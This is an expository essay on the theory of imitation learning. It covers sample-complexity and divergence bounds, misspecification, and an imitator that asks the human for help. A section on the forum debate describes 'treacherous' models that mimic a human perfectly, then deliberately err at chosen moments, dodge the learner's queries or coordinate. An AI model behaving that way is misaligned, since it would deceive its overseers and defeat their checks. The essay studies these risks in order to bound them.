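The bound can still depend on the horizon through |Π|. Suppose the clerk receives 20 kinds of request and has 5 possible actions. A class that assigns one action to each kind of request contains 5^20 policies, so ln|Π| is about 32. With δ = 0.01, the company needs about 3,700 recorded runs to bring the squared Hellinger distance down to 0.02. If the class allows a separate assignment for each of 1,000 steps, ln|Π| is a thousand times as large, and the company needs about 3.2 million runs.

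A class that allows a separate choice after every possible history is far larger still, because the number of histories grows exponentially with H. So there is no conflict with Lazzati and Metelli's result that some environments require almost a billion demonstrations.

Neural networks normally use the same parameters at every step, so their class need not grow as runs get longer. If the parameters are continuous, the class is infinite, and Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate every member of the class to within an error proportional to 1/H. For a fixed number of parameters, this adds only a term that grows with the logarithm of H. However, the fixed network must still be able to represent the human over longer runs.

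### The price of one in a million

Suppose ln(|Π|/δ) is 10,000 and the company has recorded a million runs. The squared Hellinger distance is then at most 0.02, so the assistant's probability of any event is within 0.14 of the clerk's. If the clerk never causes the event, the assistant's probability of it is at most 0.02, because it cannot exceed the squared distance.

If the clerk never varies, the total variation distance (TV) is the probability that the assistant deviates anywhere in a run. The clerk never produces such a run, so TV too is at most 0.02. In this case, TV falls in proportion to 1/n. If the clerk does vary, the bound on TV falls only as 1/√n, and Foster and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable for the loss of reward.

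A limit of 0.02 on ruin is useless to most companies. To bring it down to one in a million from this guarantee alone, the company needs

$$n=\frac{2\times10^{4}}{10^{-6}}=2\times10^{10}$$

recorded runs. At four quarters a year, a single clerk would take five billion years to produce them.

A cleverer proof could not reduce this number by much. Suppose the class leaves open 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each about whether the clerk would do something ruinous in a particular rare situation. Then ln|Π| is about 6,900. Suppose also that each situation arises in one run in two billion. After two billion recorded runs, about 3,700 of the situations have never come up, so the log contains no evidence of what the clerk would do in them. Together they arise in almost two runs in a million. If training settles on the ruinous answers, the assistant misses the target even though it fits the log perfectly.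 A company that wants a better guarantee needs something besides the log, such as a prior reason to think the ruinous answers are unlikely, or a human to ask.

The figure of 10,000 for ln|Π| is also small for a modern model, since it corresponds to about 14,400 bits, or 900 parameters of 16 bits each. For a network with a billion such parameters, ln|Π| can be as high as 11 billion. Counting policies overstates the difficulty, because many parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour, but there is no agreed alternative. Foster and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a complexity measure that gives the right number of demonstrations for any policy class.

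### A walking figure, an arcade game and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about the horizon in tasks whose length they could change. In each task, they recorded n runs of H steps by an expert, which was a trained neural network. They then trained a network of the same architecture, with random initial weights, on those runs, so realizability holds by design. They scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged about 1 at every horizon, and measured regret, the imitator's shortfall in average reward.

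In Walker2d, a stick figure with six controls learns to walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game with nine actions, the network receives the screen as an image. Both experts always chose the same action in a given state. As the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps, the regret hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer runs help in BeamRider because they contain more examples of the same skill.

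In the language task, the expert, a small six-layer GPT-2 model, completed strings of three kinds of brackets so that each bracket closed in the right order. The horizon H was the number of symbols still missing, and an imitator scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues summarise their results in the introduction as largely independent of the horizon, but in the results section they report that regret rose with H in this task. They attribute the rise to the expert, which has to be more complex to complete longer strings, and show as evidence that the combined size of its weight matrices grew with H. In a fourth task, in which a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, both this measure and the regret grew much less. The explanation fits the theory, though the size of the weights is only a rough proxy for how hard a policy is to learn.

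As an imitator trained on Walker2d with 500 recorded runs of 500 steps each, the estimated Hellinger distance between its trajectory distribution and the expert's predicted its average reward well. When Foster and colleagues trained with squared error instead of log loss, policies with almost the same validation loss earned quite different rewards, but the Hellinger distance remained a good predictor.

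The experiments support the claim that long runs need not make imitation harder. They provide little evidence about disasters, because a one-in-a-million failure would not show up in an average reward.

### Statistical error measured in KL

The horizon does not drop out of the corresponding bound for KL(human‖imitator). In Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, the main theorem covers models that share one policy across all steps as well as models with separate policies for each. For a shared class that contains the human, it implies that, up to a constant factor,

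$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\lesssim\frac{(HG+1)\,\ln(|\Pi_0|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here Π₀ is the set of candidate policies for a single step, and G is the largest possible log-ratio of the human's probability for an action to a candidate's. If each step has its own policy, the bound is larger only by a term logarithmic in H. The theorem also covers the case where the human's policy is outside the class, in which KL has advantages over the Hellinger distance.

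The new invoice form, used throughout one quarter in a thousand, shows where the factor H comes from. Suppose two candidates differ only on that form: one approves it with probability 99%, the other with probability 1%. With probability 37%, a log of 1,000 quarters doesn't include the form and so gives no evidence for either candidate over the other. If training then picks the wrong one, KL(human‖imitator) is about 4.5 nats and doubles if the horizon doubles. But the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.002 at any horizon.

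Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with H for any method that selects one member of the class. However, they construct it for classes with a separate policy at each step, so there are H things to learn. They extend it to shared classes with an argument about humans outside the class. The invoice example shows that this growth can also occur in a shared class that contains the human.

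A method that does not commit to one policy can avoid it. One such method starts with equal weight on every candidate, predicts each logged run in turn with the weighted mixture, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The mixture assigns the whole log at least 1/|Π| of the probability that the clerk's policy assigns it, so its expected shortfalls over n runs add up to at most ln|Π| nats. Averaging the n successive mixtures gives an imitator with a KL(human‖imitator) of at most ln|Π|/n, a bound that does not depend on H or G. On a form it has never seen, this imitator approves the first invoice about half the time and then mostly repeats that choice for the rest of the quarter. However, it must keep every candidate running and reweight them all at every step.

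When steps share parameters, the Hellinger guarantee is better for bounding ordinary events. Xu and colleagues note that Pinsker's inequality turns their result into a bound on TV of the same square-root form, but the horizon is still under the root. With ln(|Π|/δ) = 10,000, a million runs, H = 1,000 and G = 1, their KL bound is on the order of 10 nats, which is far too large for Pinsker's inequality to give a nontrivial bound on TV.

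### An imitator that asks the human

Both guarantees assume a log of many independent runs. Cohen and colleagues do without this log. Their imitator starts work at once in an environment that never resets, and it can ask the human to take over any single step. Foster and colleagues prove that, for ordinary losses, such help cannot improve the worst case by more than a constant factor unless more is assumed about the class. Cohen and colleagues instead use the help to keep the imitator from doing what the human would not do.

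The imitator begins with a finite or countable list of models of the human, with prior weights that add up to 1. The models could be all computer programs of a certain kind, with less weight on longer ones. At each step, the imitator does the following.

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the human chose. Its own actions are not evidence about the human.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those it considers plausible. A model stays on this shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The threshold α is a small number that the designer sets, and the shortlist never has more than 1/α members.
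3. Like the pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed, it gives each action the lowest probability on the shortlist and asks the human with the remaining probability, θ.

Suppose three models on the shortlist assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 to approving a refund, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 to refusing it. The imitator approves with probability 0.5, refuses with probability 0.3 and asks the human with probability 0.2. If the first model is the true one, the refund is approved with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, compared with 0.6 if the human always decided. In general, if the true model is on the shortlist, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the human. Log-loss training does not guarantee this one-sided ratio bound.

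In the travel-agency simulation, the imitator had about half a million models of the agent, each made up of twelve probabilities, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps in one run, the shortlisted models assigned one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. The imitator asked for help roughly 487 times, or at 1.5% of the 32,768 steps. Clients needed a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

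### What the theorems promise

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of actions and t the number of steps so far. The theorems depend on a constant

$$C=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Theorem 1 bounds the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime by C, so the expected number of questions in t steps is at most C^(1/3)·t^(2/3). The imitator may keep asking forever, but less and less often. The cube reflects how the imitator learns, since disagreement among the models shrinks only when the human acts, which happens with probability θ.

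Theorem 2 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model never leaves the shortlist. This holds because the inverse of the true model's weight does not rise in expectation as evidence comes in, so it is unlikely ever to reach 1/α. A designer who wants 99% confidence must set α to a hundredth of w, which requires an estimate of w. Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it.

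Theorem 4 bounds KL(imitator‖human) over the first t steps by roughly C^(1/3)·t^(2/3), provided that the true model stays on the shortlist and that the environment responds to actions and not to who took them. The bound per step tends to zero as t grows, but the total bound keeps growing. A commenter on michaelcohen's post asked how much data would bring the divergence between trajectories down to a given level, and Cohen replied that the bound does not approach zero with any amount of data.

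Theorem 5 states that if the human causes a bad event with probability p, then the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model is still on the shortlist is at most about t²C/(ln(1/p))³ for very small p. This bound tends to zero with p, but extremely slowly. The inequality behind the theorem gives a nontrivial bound only if p is below e^(−(t²C)^(1/3)).

In the travel-agency simulation, C is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models started with equal weight. Theorem 1 then gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁵⁰, which does not constrain the sum it applies to, because that sum cannot exceed 32,768. Theorem 5 applies only to events that the human causes with a probability below e^(−6×10¹⁹). The imitator did much better than these theorems guarantee. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness, since it is on the fourth power of 1/w when α is a fixed fraction of w, and they don't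 know whether it can be improved.

The result is much stronger for events that the human never causes. The imitator cannot cause such an event while the true model is on the shortlist, so the probability that it ever does is at most α/w. In the simulation, this limit is about five in a billion. To get a limit of one in a million, an offline learner with 10,000 nats of uncertainty needs 20 billion recorded runs, while this imitator needs only a small enough α. However, a smaller α makes it ask the human more questions. With equal weights on e^10,000 models, 1/w is e^10,000, and the theorem's limit on the number of questions is too large to be useful.

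### Hypotheses that err only once

Commenters on the post mainly disputed whether the learner could really need to ask so many questions. One critic described a hard case with N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which are right. The hypotheses therefore disagree at every decision, and since the learner can't tell which disagreement marks the catastrophe, it has to ask all N times. With equal weights, N is 1/w.

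Learning normally takes far fewer questions. If each question rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, about 20 questions are enough for a million hypotheses, compared with a million questions in the hard case. The critic thought w might be less than 2 to the power −10¹⁴ for a realistic model of a person, which would make needing 1/w questions hopeless.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions can grow at least as fast as 1/w, and added that the proven bound is worse. But he found such growth preposterous as a description of early learning. If the first thing the human writes is a particular paragraph, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one will have predicted something else, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The problem arises, if at all, once the only serious rivals are "treacherous" models, the forum's term for models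 that could predict the human perfectly but deliberately err at a moment of their choosing. Cohen argued that the number of questions then depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' total weight to the true model's weight, which should be far smaller than 1/w.

The critic was still worried about this ratio because, if models are a trillion bits long, a treacherous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. There would then be about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models simpler than the intended one, since a short program can be padded with useless bits in many ways. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model is shorter. A treacherous model has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate, so the part that predicts the human should be simpler than the whole. The critic replied that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can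 generate a long one and then run it.

They also disagreed about when treacherous models would act. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few moments, when a wrong action does the most damage, so one question would expose many of them. The models would gain as a group by spreading out and exhausting the human's patience, but no single model gains by choosing a worse moment. The critic answered that a competent model would avoid any moment when it expected the learner to ask. With a billion such models, a learner that can ask a billion questions should expect to lose about as much as the billionth-best opportunity offers. Cohen objected that the models have to commit first. The learner asks when a model on the shortlist dissents, so it doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous.

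Another commenter, Evan, suggested that treacherous models might cooperate by imitating the human perfectly until the true model dropped off the shortlist, and then all erring together. If α is small enough, Theorem 2 rules this out except with probability α/w. The timing of the errors therefore determines how often the human has to answer, but does not weaken the safety guarantee.

Another commenter sketched a procedure that needs fewer questions in the simplest setting, with two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. It assumes that the true hypothesis has a weight of at least w and that the dangerous ones weigh at most m in total. The learner takes an action if the hypotheses in favour outweigh those against by more than m, or if none are against. Otherwise it asks the human. For about the first log₂(1/m) questions, each answer eliminates roughly half of the remaining weight. For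 about m/w questions after that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight w or more. If w is 10⁻¹² and m is 10⁻⁹, the total is about a thousand questions instead of a trillion.

The critic accepted that this settles the number of questions for humans whose behavior never varies, and expected the number to be about (m/w)² for those whose behavior does. The critic also saw a significant chance that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and doubted that efficient learning methods would maintain many hypotheses at all. Training a neural network is more like searching for the single best hypothesis, which leaves no disagreement between hypotheses to detect.

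The procedure also assumes that a learner without dangerous hypotheses would be safe. Its proposer pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that a similar assumption, made one step at a time, would be too weak, because a sequence of actions could be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

Nobody in the exchange had measured m/w, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the dangerous hypotheses behave exactly like the true one until they err.

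## Why a misspecified model may never come close

The guarantees for trained imitators assumed that the clerk's exact policy was among the candidates. If it isn't, part of the distance between the clerk and the assistant remains however many quarters the company records. That part is the misspecification floor, the distance from the human to the best model in the class:

$$\text{floor}=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D(P,P_\pi)$$

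Here P is the clerk's trajectory distribution, P_π is the distribution of a candidate π from the class Π, and D can be the total variation distance (TV), the squared Hellinger distance or KL(human‖imitator). Each choice of D has its own floor, and the best model under one choice can be among the worst under another. A training procedure that outputs a single member of Π cannot get closer to the clerk's distribution than the floor.

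### Small gaps at every step

Suppose the clerk picks option A half the time, and every model in the class picks it at least 51% of the time, whatever the history. The squared Hellinger distance at each step is then at least h² = 0.0001, and the overlap with the clerk's distribution shrinks exponentially, as it did for a single assistant with this preference. For every model in the class,

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\Big(1-\frac{h^2}{2}\Big)^{H}$$

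This puts the TV floor above 0.39 at 10,000 steps and above 0.99 at 100,000. When the class contained the human, longer runs did not cause this harm, because they also supplied more evidence against candidates that were slightly off. Here the evidence counts against every candidate, and the learner has no better one to switch to.

The floor grows this way only if the gap occurs after most histories. If the class can represent everything the clerk does except the handling of a new invoice form, which appears in one quarter in a thousand, the TV floor is at most 0.001, however long the quarter is. But KL(human‖imitator) adds up over the steps, so its floor keeps rising with the number of invoices on the new form.

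### Account A or account B

Each morning, the clerk silently chooses payment account A or B with equal probability and uses it for all ten of that day's payments. Each day is one trajectory, so H = 10. Every model in the class picks A with some fixed probability at each step, which does not depend on the earlier payments.

Over many logged days, half of the payments at each step come from A. The candidate with the highest likelihood is therefore a fair coin, tossed separately for each payment. It matches the marginal distribution at every step, but it produces each of the 1,024 possible sequences equally often, while the clerk produces only two of them. The TV is 2 × (1/2 − 1/1,024), or 0.998.

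A model that always picks A has a much lower TV of 0.5. Log-loss training will almost never produce it, because the model gives probability zero to any day when the clerk used B, so one such day in the log makes its log-loss infinite.

| | Fair coin at each step | Always A |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.91 | 0.59 |
| KL(human‖imitator), in nats | 6.2 | infinite |
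| KL(imitator‖human), in nats | infinite | 0.69 |
| Probability of a day that mixes A and B | 99.8% | 0 |

The smallest total variation distance from the clerk that any model in the class can reach is 0.5, to within two parts in a trillion, and the model trained with log loss ends up almost twice as far away. If mixing accounts on the same day causes harm, for example because suppliers get paid twice, the learned model causes that harm almost every day, while the clerk never does.

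The problem remains even when the loss is finite. A model that picks A with probability 0.933 at each step also has a TV of almost exactly 0.5, and its KL(human‖imitator) is finite, at 13.2 nats. Log-loss training still picks the fair coin, because its KL is only 6.2 nats. The model with the smallest KL in this direction is not the one with the smallest TV.

The clerk's behaviour is easy to copy. A model that remembers only the previous payment can match it exactly by tossing a coin for the first payment and then repeating the result. A procedure that tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to run "always A" or "always B" for the day also matches it exactly. The class contains "always A" and "always B" but not this daily mixture of them, so the floor does not apply to the mixture. Ordinary Bayesian averaging would not find the mixture, because it weights each candidate by its fit to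 the whole log, and the fair coin fits best.

### Log loss when a good model exists

The floor in this example is high, so no member of the class is a good imitator. A more worrying case is one where the class contains a model very close to the human and training passes it over. Rohatgi and colleagues measure this failure with an approximation ratio C, the smallest number for which a learner guarantees

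$$H^2(P,Q)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}H^2(P,P_\pi)+\text{sampling error}$$

where Q is the learned model's trajectory distribution and the sampling error vanishes with enough data. If the class contains the human, the minimum is zero and C doesn't matter. Otherwise, C is the factor by which the learner may miss the best model even with unlimited data.

They prove that log-loss behaviour cloning can have a large C even when the class contains only two models. In a version of their construction adapted to the clerk's desk, each quarter has 1,000 requests, and the clerk always gives the same response to a given request. The first model copies the clerk perfectly except in the one quarter in a thousand that has the new invoice form, when it chooses each response by a fair coin toss. The second model handles the new form perfectly, but in half of all quarters it has a 20% chance of getting the first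 request wrong.

The first model deviates from the clerk in one of every thousand quarters, so its TV is 0.001. The second deviates in one of every ten, so its TV is 0.1. But the average log-loss per quarter is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the first model and 0.5 × ln(1/0.8), or 0.11 nats, for the second. Given enough data, training selects the second model, even though its TV from the clerk is a hundred times as large.

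Log loss adds up every surprising action in a spoiled quarter, while TV counts the quarter only once, so the first model's log loss grows with the length of the quarter. With 10,000 requests per quarter, its log loss is 6.9 nats, although its TV is still 0.001. Training would then prefer even a model that gets the first request of every quarter wrong 99% of the time.

Let W be the largest factor by which the human's probability for an action can exceed a candidate's. Rohatgi and colleagues show that C is of order H log W for log-loss behaviour cloning, and that no sharper analysis can remove either factor. For H = 1,000 and W = 20, C is about 3,000, ignoring constants. Since the squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, the guarantee then rules nothing out unless the best model's squared distance from the human is below about 0.0007. If W is unbounded, so is C. For any small ε, there are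 two-model classes in which one model is within ε of the human but training picks the other, whose distance from the human does not shrink with ε.

Two repairs help a little. In the basic guarantee, C includes a factor of 1/δ, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, so 99% confidence multiplies C by 100. The first repair removes this factor by training models on separate portions of the log and choosing among them with a more robust test. The second removes W by mixing a tiny share of the demonstrator's own action probabilities into every candidate during training, so no logged action can have a probability near zero. This requires access to the demonstrator's probabilities, which is possible when a large language model teaches a smaller one but not when the demonstrator is a clerk.

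### An estimator with a constant ratio

The robust test is the ρ-estimator, which statisticians developed for models that are slightly wrong. It compares candidates in pairs. If x is the probability of a logged run under a candidate divided by its probability under a rival, the candidate receives the penalty

$$\tau(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}}$$

which lies between −1 and 1. The ρ-estimator picks the candidate whose total penalty against its strongest rival is lowest. A run that is impossible under the candidate costs it 1, where log loss would charge an infinite amount.

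In the invoice example, the first model's penalty is almost exactly 1 in each quarter with the new form, which adds 0.001 to its average over all quarters. Its penalty is −0.056 in the half of all quarters where the second model may make an error on the first request, which adds −0.028 to the average. The total is negative, so the ρ-estimator correctly picks the first model.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ρ-estimator's C depends on neither H nor W, and that its sampling error matches that of log loss in the realizable case. Misspecification therefore doesn't have to cause more errors over a longer horizon, because the data contain enough information to find a model nearly as good as the best. But the constant in their proof is 68, so the bound guarantees nothing if the squared Hellinger floor exceeds about 0.03. In the A-or-B example the floor is 0.59, and if "always A" and the fair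 coin are the only candidates, even the ρ-estimator narrowly picks the coin.

The ρ-estimator is impractical for training a neural network. Its penalty depends on the product of the probability ratios over the whole run, so it does not split into one term per step as log loss does. Training would also have to search for the best candidate and that candidate's strongest rival at the same time. The estimator works well as a final test among a dozen trained models, because a computer can compare every pair.

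### The barrier at order H

Replacing log loss with another per-step loss cannot bring C below order H if the model class has separate parameters for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this bound holds for every method that chooses the model's behaviour one step at a time. More data would not help, because the bound holds even if the method is given the human's exact policy up to the current step.

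In the proof, the human always outputs the same secret sequence of H bits, and each run begins with a context, which is a random string of H bits. At each step, the learner must pick a component labelled with a guess at the whole secret. The component outputs the matching bit of that guess, but fails if the context equals the guess. The best model uses the true secret as its guess at every step, so it fails in only one of the 2^H contexts. A learner that has seen only the first few bits has to guess the rest. Its guess turns out to be wrong at about half the steps, so it has to switch, and each new guess adds another context in which the model fails.

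The floor in this construction is exponentially small. With 100 steps, the best model fails in about one run in 10³⁰, and even a hundred times that rate would be negligible in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee better than order H for this kind of training, but it doesn't show that such a loss occurs at realistic levels of misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open question. For log loss itself, the invoice example is enough, because its floor is one quarter in a thousand.

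Methods that look at whole trajectories avoid this barrier but face a computational one. Log-loss training is fast for a simple class in which an action's probability depends on a weighted sum of known features. But Rohatgi and colleagues show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm for this class can have a C that grows more slowly than every power of H. The assumption is that it is hard to find a hidden set of bit positions from the parities of those bits when some of the parities are wrong. The result does not rule out a C of order √H, and it does not cover learners that can see the human's probabilities.

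They also give a partial trade-off for two-action classes of this kind. The algorithm cuts the trajectory into blocks of K steps and learns each block as a unit with a version of the ρ-estimator. This reduces C to order H/K, but the data and computing time required rise steeply with K. In the example of the clerk who settles on an account for the day, a model that chooses all ten payments as one block has no floor.

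### The same failure measured in KL

Xu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. If both the learner's error and the floor are measured in KL(human‖imitator), log-loss training has an approximation ratio of 1 + ε for any ε > 0, however long the horizon. The horizon affects only the sampling error, which also grows as ε shrinks. As in the realizable case, the theorem assumes a bound G on the log-ratio of the human's action probabilities to a candidate's.

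Lowering the ratio to exactly 1 would make the sampling error shrink more slowly. Xu and colleagues construct cases in which any learner that outputs a member of the class has a KL above the best achievable in the class by at least a multiple of H/√n, with a probability that does not shrink as the number of runs n grows. The sampling error in their theorem falls much faster, as 1/n.

The two results are compatible because log loss is an estimate of KL, so training naturally finds the model that is best in KL. The best model in Hellinger distance may be a different one. With unlimited data, let Q be the learned distribution and Q′ that of the model closest to the human in Hellinger distance. Then

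$$H^2(P,Q)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\le\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q')\le(2+H\ln W)\,H^2(P,Q')$$

The first inequality is standard, and the second holds because training minimises KL. The third is a known bound on KL for distributions whose ratio is at most W^H, the largest ratio possible over H steps. The factor H log W thus comes from converting one distance to the other.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the amplification is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. They prefer the horizon to appear in the sampling error, which more data reduces. But a bound on events must ultimately be stated in TV, and an imitator can satisfy the KL guarantee perfectly and still be useless by that measure. In the A-or-B example, the fair coin attains the KL floor exactly, so its ratio is 1. The floor is (H − 1) × ln 2 nats, which grows with H. At ten steps, it is 6.2 nats and the coin's TV is 0.998. Xu and colleagues note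 that the floor typically rises with H because longer sequences are harder to match. Measuring in KL therefore moves the horizon from the ratio into the floor, and more data reduces neither. Rohatgi and colleagues also point out that the KL floor can be infinite even when the Hellinger floor is arbitrarily small.

### Information that the model lacks

A model may fail to match the clerk because the clerk has information the model never receives. Suppose that on one request in a thousand, the clerk has overheard a remark that reveals whether the claim is genuine, and each answer is equally likely. Without the remark, the model is wrong on half of these requests. Over 1,000 requests, it makes at least one such error in about 39% of runs (1 − 0.9995^1000).

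Whether this counts as a distance depends on what the trajectory includes. If it includes the remark, the TV is 0.39. If it includes only requests and replies, the clerk's decisions on these claims look like coin tosses, and a model that tosses a coin appears to match them perfectly. But customers with genuine claims complain when they are refused, and the clerk never refuses a genuine claim. After the same recorded history and the same refusal, the environment therefore responds differently to the assistant than to the clerk. That violates the condition that both face the same environment, so a small TV computed from the log no longer bounds anything that happens later.

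Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, study this problem for simulated robots. Their expert sees the true state of the simulation, while the imitator sees only observations. With probability 1 − δ an observation reveals the state, and with probability δ it may be misleading. They prove that in some environments, every imitator has a trajectory TV of at least order min(1, δH) from the expert, even if it remembers the entire past. In their construction, the state is redrawn at random at every step, so earlier observations contain no information about the current state.

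Memory helps if the hidden state evolves predictably. With S possible states, deterministic dynamics and an imitator that remembers the last L observations, Song and colleagues bound the TV by a term of order δ plus

$$2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

With δ = 0.001, 100 states and 1,000 steps, the second term exceeds 1 for a memory of four observations and is below 0.0001 for a memory of eight. The rest of the bound is of order δ and does not grow with the horizon. It comes mostly from the first few steps, when the imitator has too few observations to identify the state. The bound applies to a method that has unlimited data and consults the expert about situations the imitator reaches.

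Plain behaviour cloning has an extra difficulty when it uses memory. In the log, the clerk's past actions are evidence of what the clerk knew. Suppose the clerk avoids account A on days when the bank has frozen it. A model with memory learns that a first payment from A means A is safe to use. In deployment, the model's first payment is a guess, but if it guesses A, it treats that payment as evidence that A is safe and uses A all day.

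Song and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon in simulated walker, dog and humanoid tasks. The expert used the full state, while the imitator saw only the last three observations. As the horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, the shortfall in normalised reward grew strongly for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger, which queries the expert. Foster and colleagues had found little effect of the horizon in similar tasks where the imitator could represent the expert. Song and colleagues infer that misspecification, rather than too little data, may be the main reason behaviour cloning's errors grow with the horizon. The two papers used different set-ups, so comparing them supports this inference but does not isolate the cause.

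Further tests added random noise to the movements of the humanoid and the dog, which made the hidden state less predictable. Remembering more observations then did not help the imitator, as the theory suggests, but choosing a different expert did. Experts that had trained with more noise than the target environment had were often better to imitate, probably because they act similarly in similar states, so mistaking one state for another does less damage. When a model imitates a human, missing information raises the minimum error only where the human would have acted on that information.

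### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous quantities such as angles or forces, a tiny error can make the TV equal to 1. Suppose a human always turns a valve to exactly 30 degrees and the imitator always turns it to 30.001. The event "the angle is exactly 30" has probability 1 under the human and 0 under the imitator. After a single step, the TV is therefore 1, the squared Hellinger distance is 2, and KL is infinite in both directions, even though the outcome is practically the same.

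*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data doesn't fix this. Suppose a human's action is an unknown function of a number between 0 and 1, with a slope of at most 1. From n exact examples, a learner can predict the action to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its probability of getting the action exactly right is zero for every n. This is not strictly misspecification, because the class contains the human. But the class is infinite and no finite log is enough to identify the right member, so the distance stays at its maximum, as it would with a floor of 1. The horizon-free guarantee of Foster and colleagues therefore gives no useful bound for a perfectly steady human with continuous actions.

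The TV becomes meaningful again if the human's actions vary slightly. Suppose they are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the imitator's actions have the same distribution except that the mean is shifted by σ/100. The TV is then 0.004 for one step, 0.13 for 1,000 steps and 0.38 for 10,000. Alternatively, a designer could round all actions to a grid, which would make exact matches possible but introduce a small rounding error.

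Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors of this kind can grow exponentially. They consider imitators whose action is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with random noise that has the same distribution in every state. In their examples, the human is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out whether or not the human acts. Even so, over H steps the deployed imitator's error can reach 1.05^H times its error on the human's own states, up to constants and a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

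The proof uses two possible worlds that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has its own physics and its own expert, whose corrections keep that world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both worlds, but it would be a poor imitation. A smooth imitator that matches the demonstrations must respond to small deviations in a way that enlarges them in at least one of the worlds. The demonstrations contain no such deviations, so there is no way to tell from them which world is the real one.

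Some widely used robotics techniques fall outside the theorem. In simulations of the hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary regression accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and committing to several actions at a time improved it further. Varied demonstrations also let plain behaviour cloning avoid exponential error growth, if the human's states spread smoothly enough to cover the neighbourhood of the usual path and the human's corrections keep the system stable. But if the system is unstable without corrections, the error can double at every step, whatever policy or training method the designer uses.

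### Closeness within a tolerance

Since exact matches are unattainable, a natural alternative is the marginal imitation loss, which ignores differences smaller than a tolerance ε. *Imitating Complex Trajectories* (Block, Pfrommer and Simchowitz, 2023), an earlier version of the robotics paper that used this measure, shows how to keep this loss small by adding noise. During training, the method adds random noise of size σ to the recorded states but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. In deployment, it adds the same noise to the state before passing it to the policy.

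The noise makes the imitator insensitive to small deviations. Suppose a robot arm is 1 millimetre off the human's path and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The TV between the distributions of the two noisy positions is then only about 0.04, so the policy almost always acts as it would have on the human's path. Meanwhile, a low-level controller steers the arm back towards the planned motion. Designers often add noise in training but not in deployment, where the policy then receives cleaner inputs than those it learned from.

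More noise makes the imitator's choices steadier but its movements less precise. In the main theorem of Block and colleagues, the probability of disagreement includes a term proportional to ε/σ for each block of actions, and the final tolerance includes one proportional to σ. The result also requires a training procedure that can learn the human's distribution over actions.

The guarantee bounds the probability of being in a bad region at a given step t, provided that the human keeps some distance from the region. If B is a set of states and B^ε contains every state within ε of B, then

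$$Q_t(B)\le P_t(B^{\varepsilon})+\text{loss}$$

where the loss is the highest probability of disagreement at any step. This holds because, when the two runs agree to within ε and the imitator is in B, the human must be in B^ε. If the human always passes a glass at a distance of 5 millimetres and the tolerance is 2, the imitator rarely touches the glass at that step. If the human passes it at 1 millimetre, the bound allows the imitator to touch it every time, so the guarantee is weakest for skilled work with small margins.

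It also fails for events in which a small numerical error has a large effect. For example, an account number that is off by one sends the money to a stranger. The same applies when the human habitually works just below a limit and crossing it immediately triggers an alarm, a fine or a breakage.

The bound also doesn't cover patterns over several steps, as with the imitator that slipped on all hundred steps or on none. In the A-or-B example, if the state doesn't record earlier payments, the fair coin has a marginal imitation loss of zero at every tolerance, yet it mixes A and B almost every day. Block and colleagues' bound on the joint distribution of a whole trajectory requires the human's memory to be short and either the human's or the imitator's choices to change gradually from one state to the next.

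## The safety argument, premise by premise

The bounds support an argument that an imitator is nearly as safe as the person it copies. Let P be the clerk's trajectory distribution, Q the assistant's, and B a harmful event, such as paying the company's reserves to a fraudster.

1. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is at most d.
2. The clerk causes B with probability at most q.
3. The assistant works in the setting for which the distance holds.
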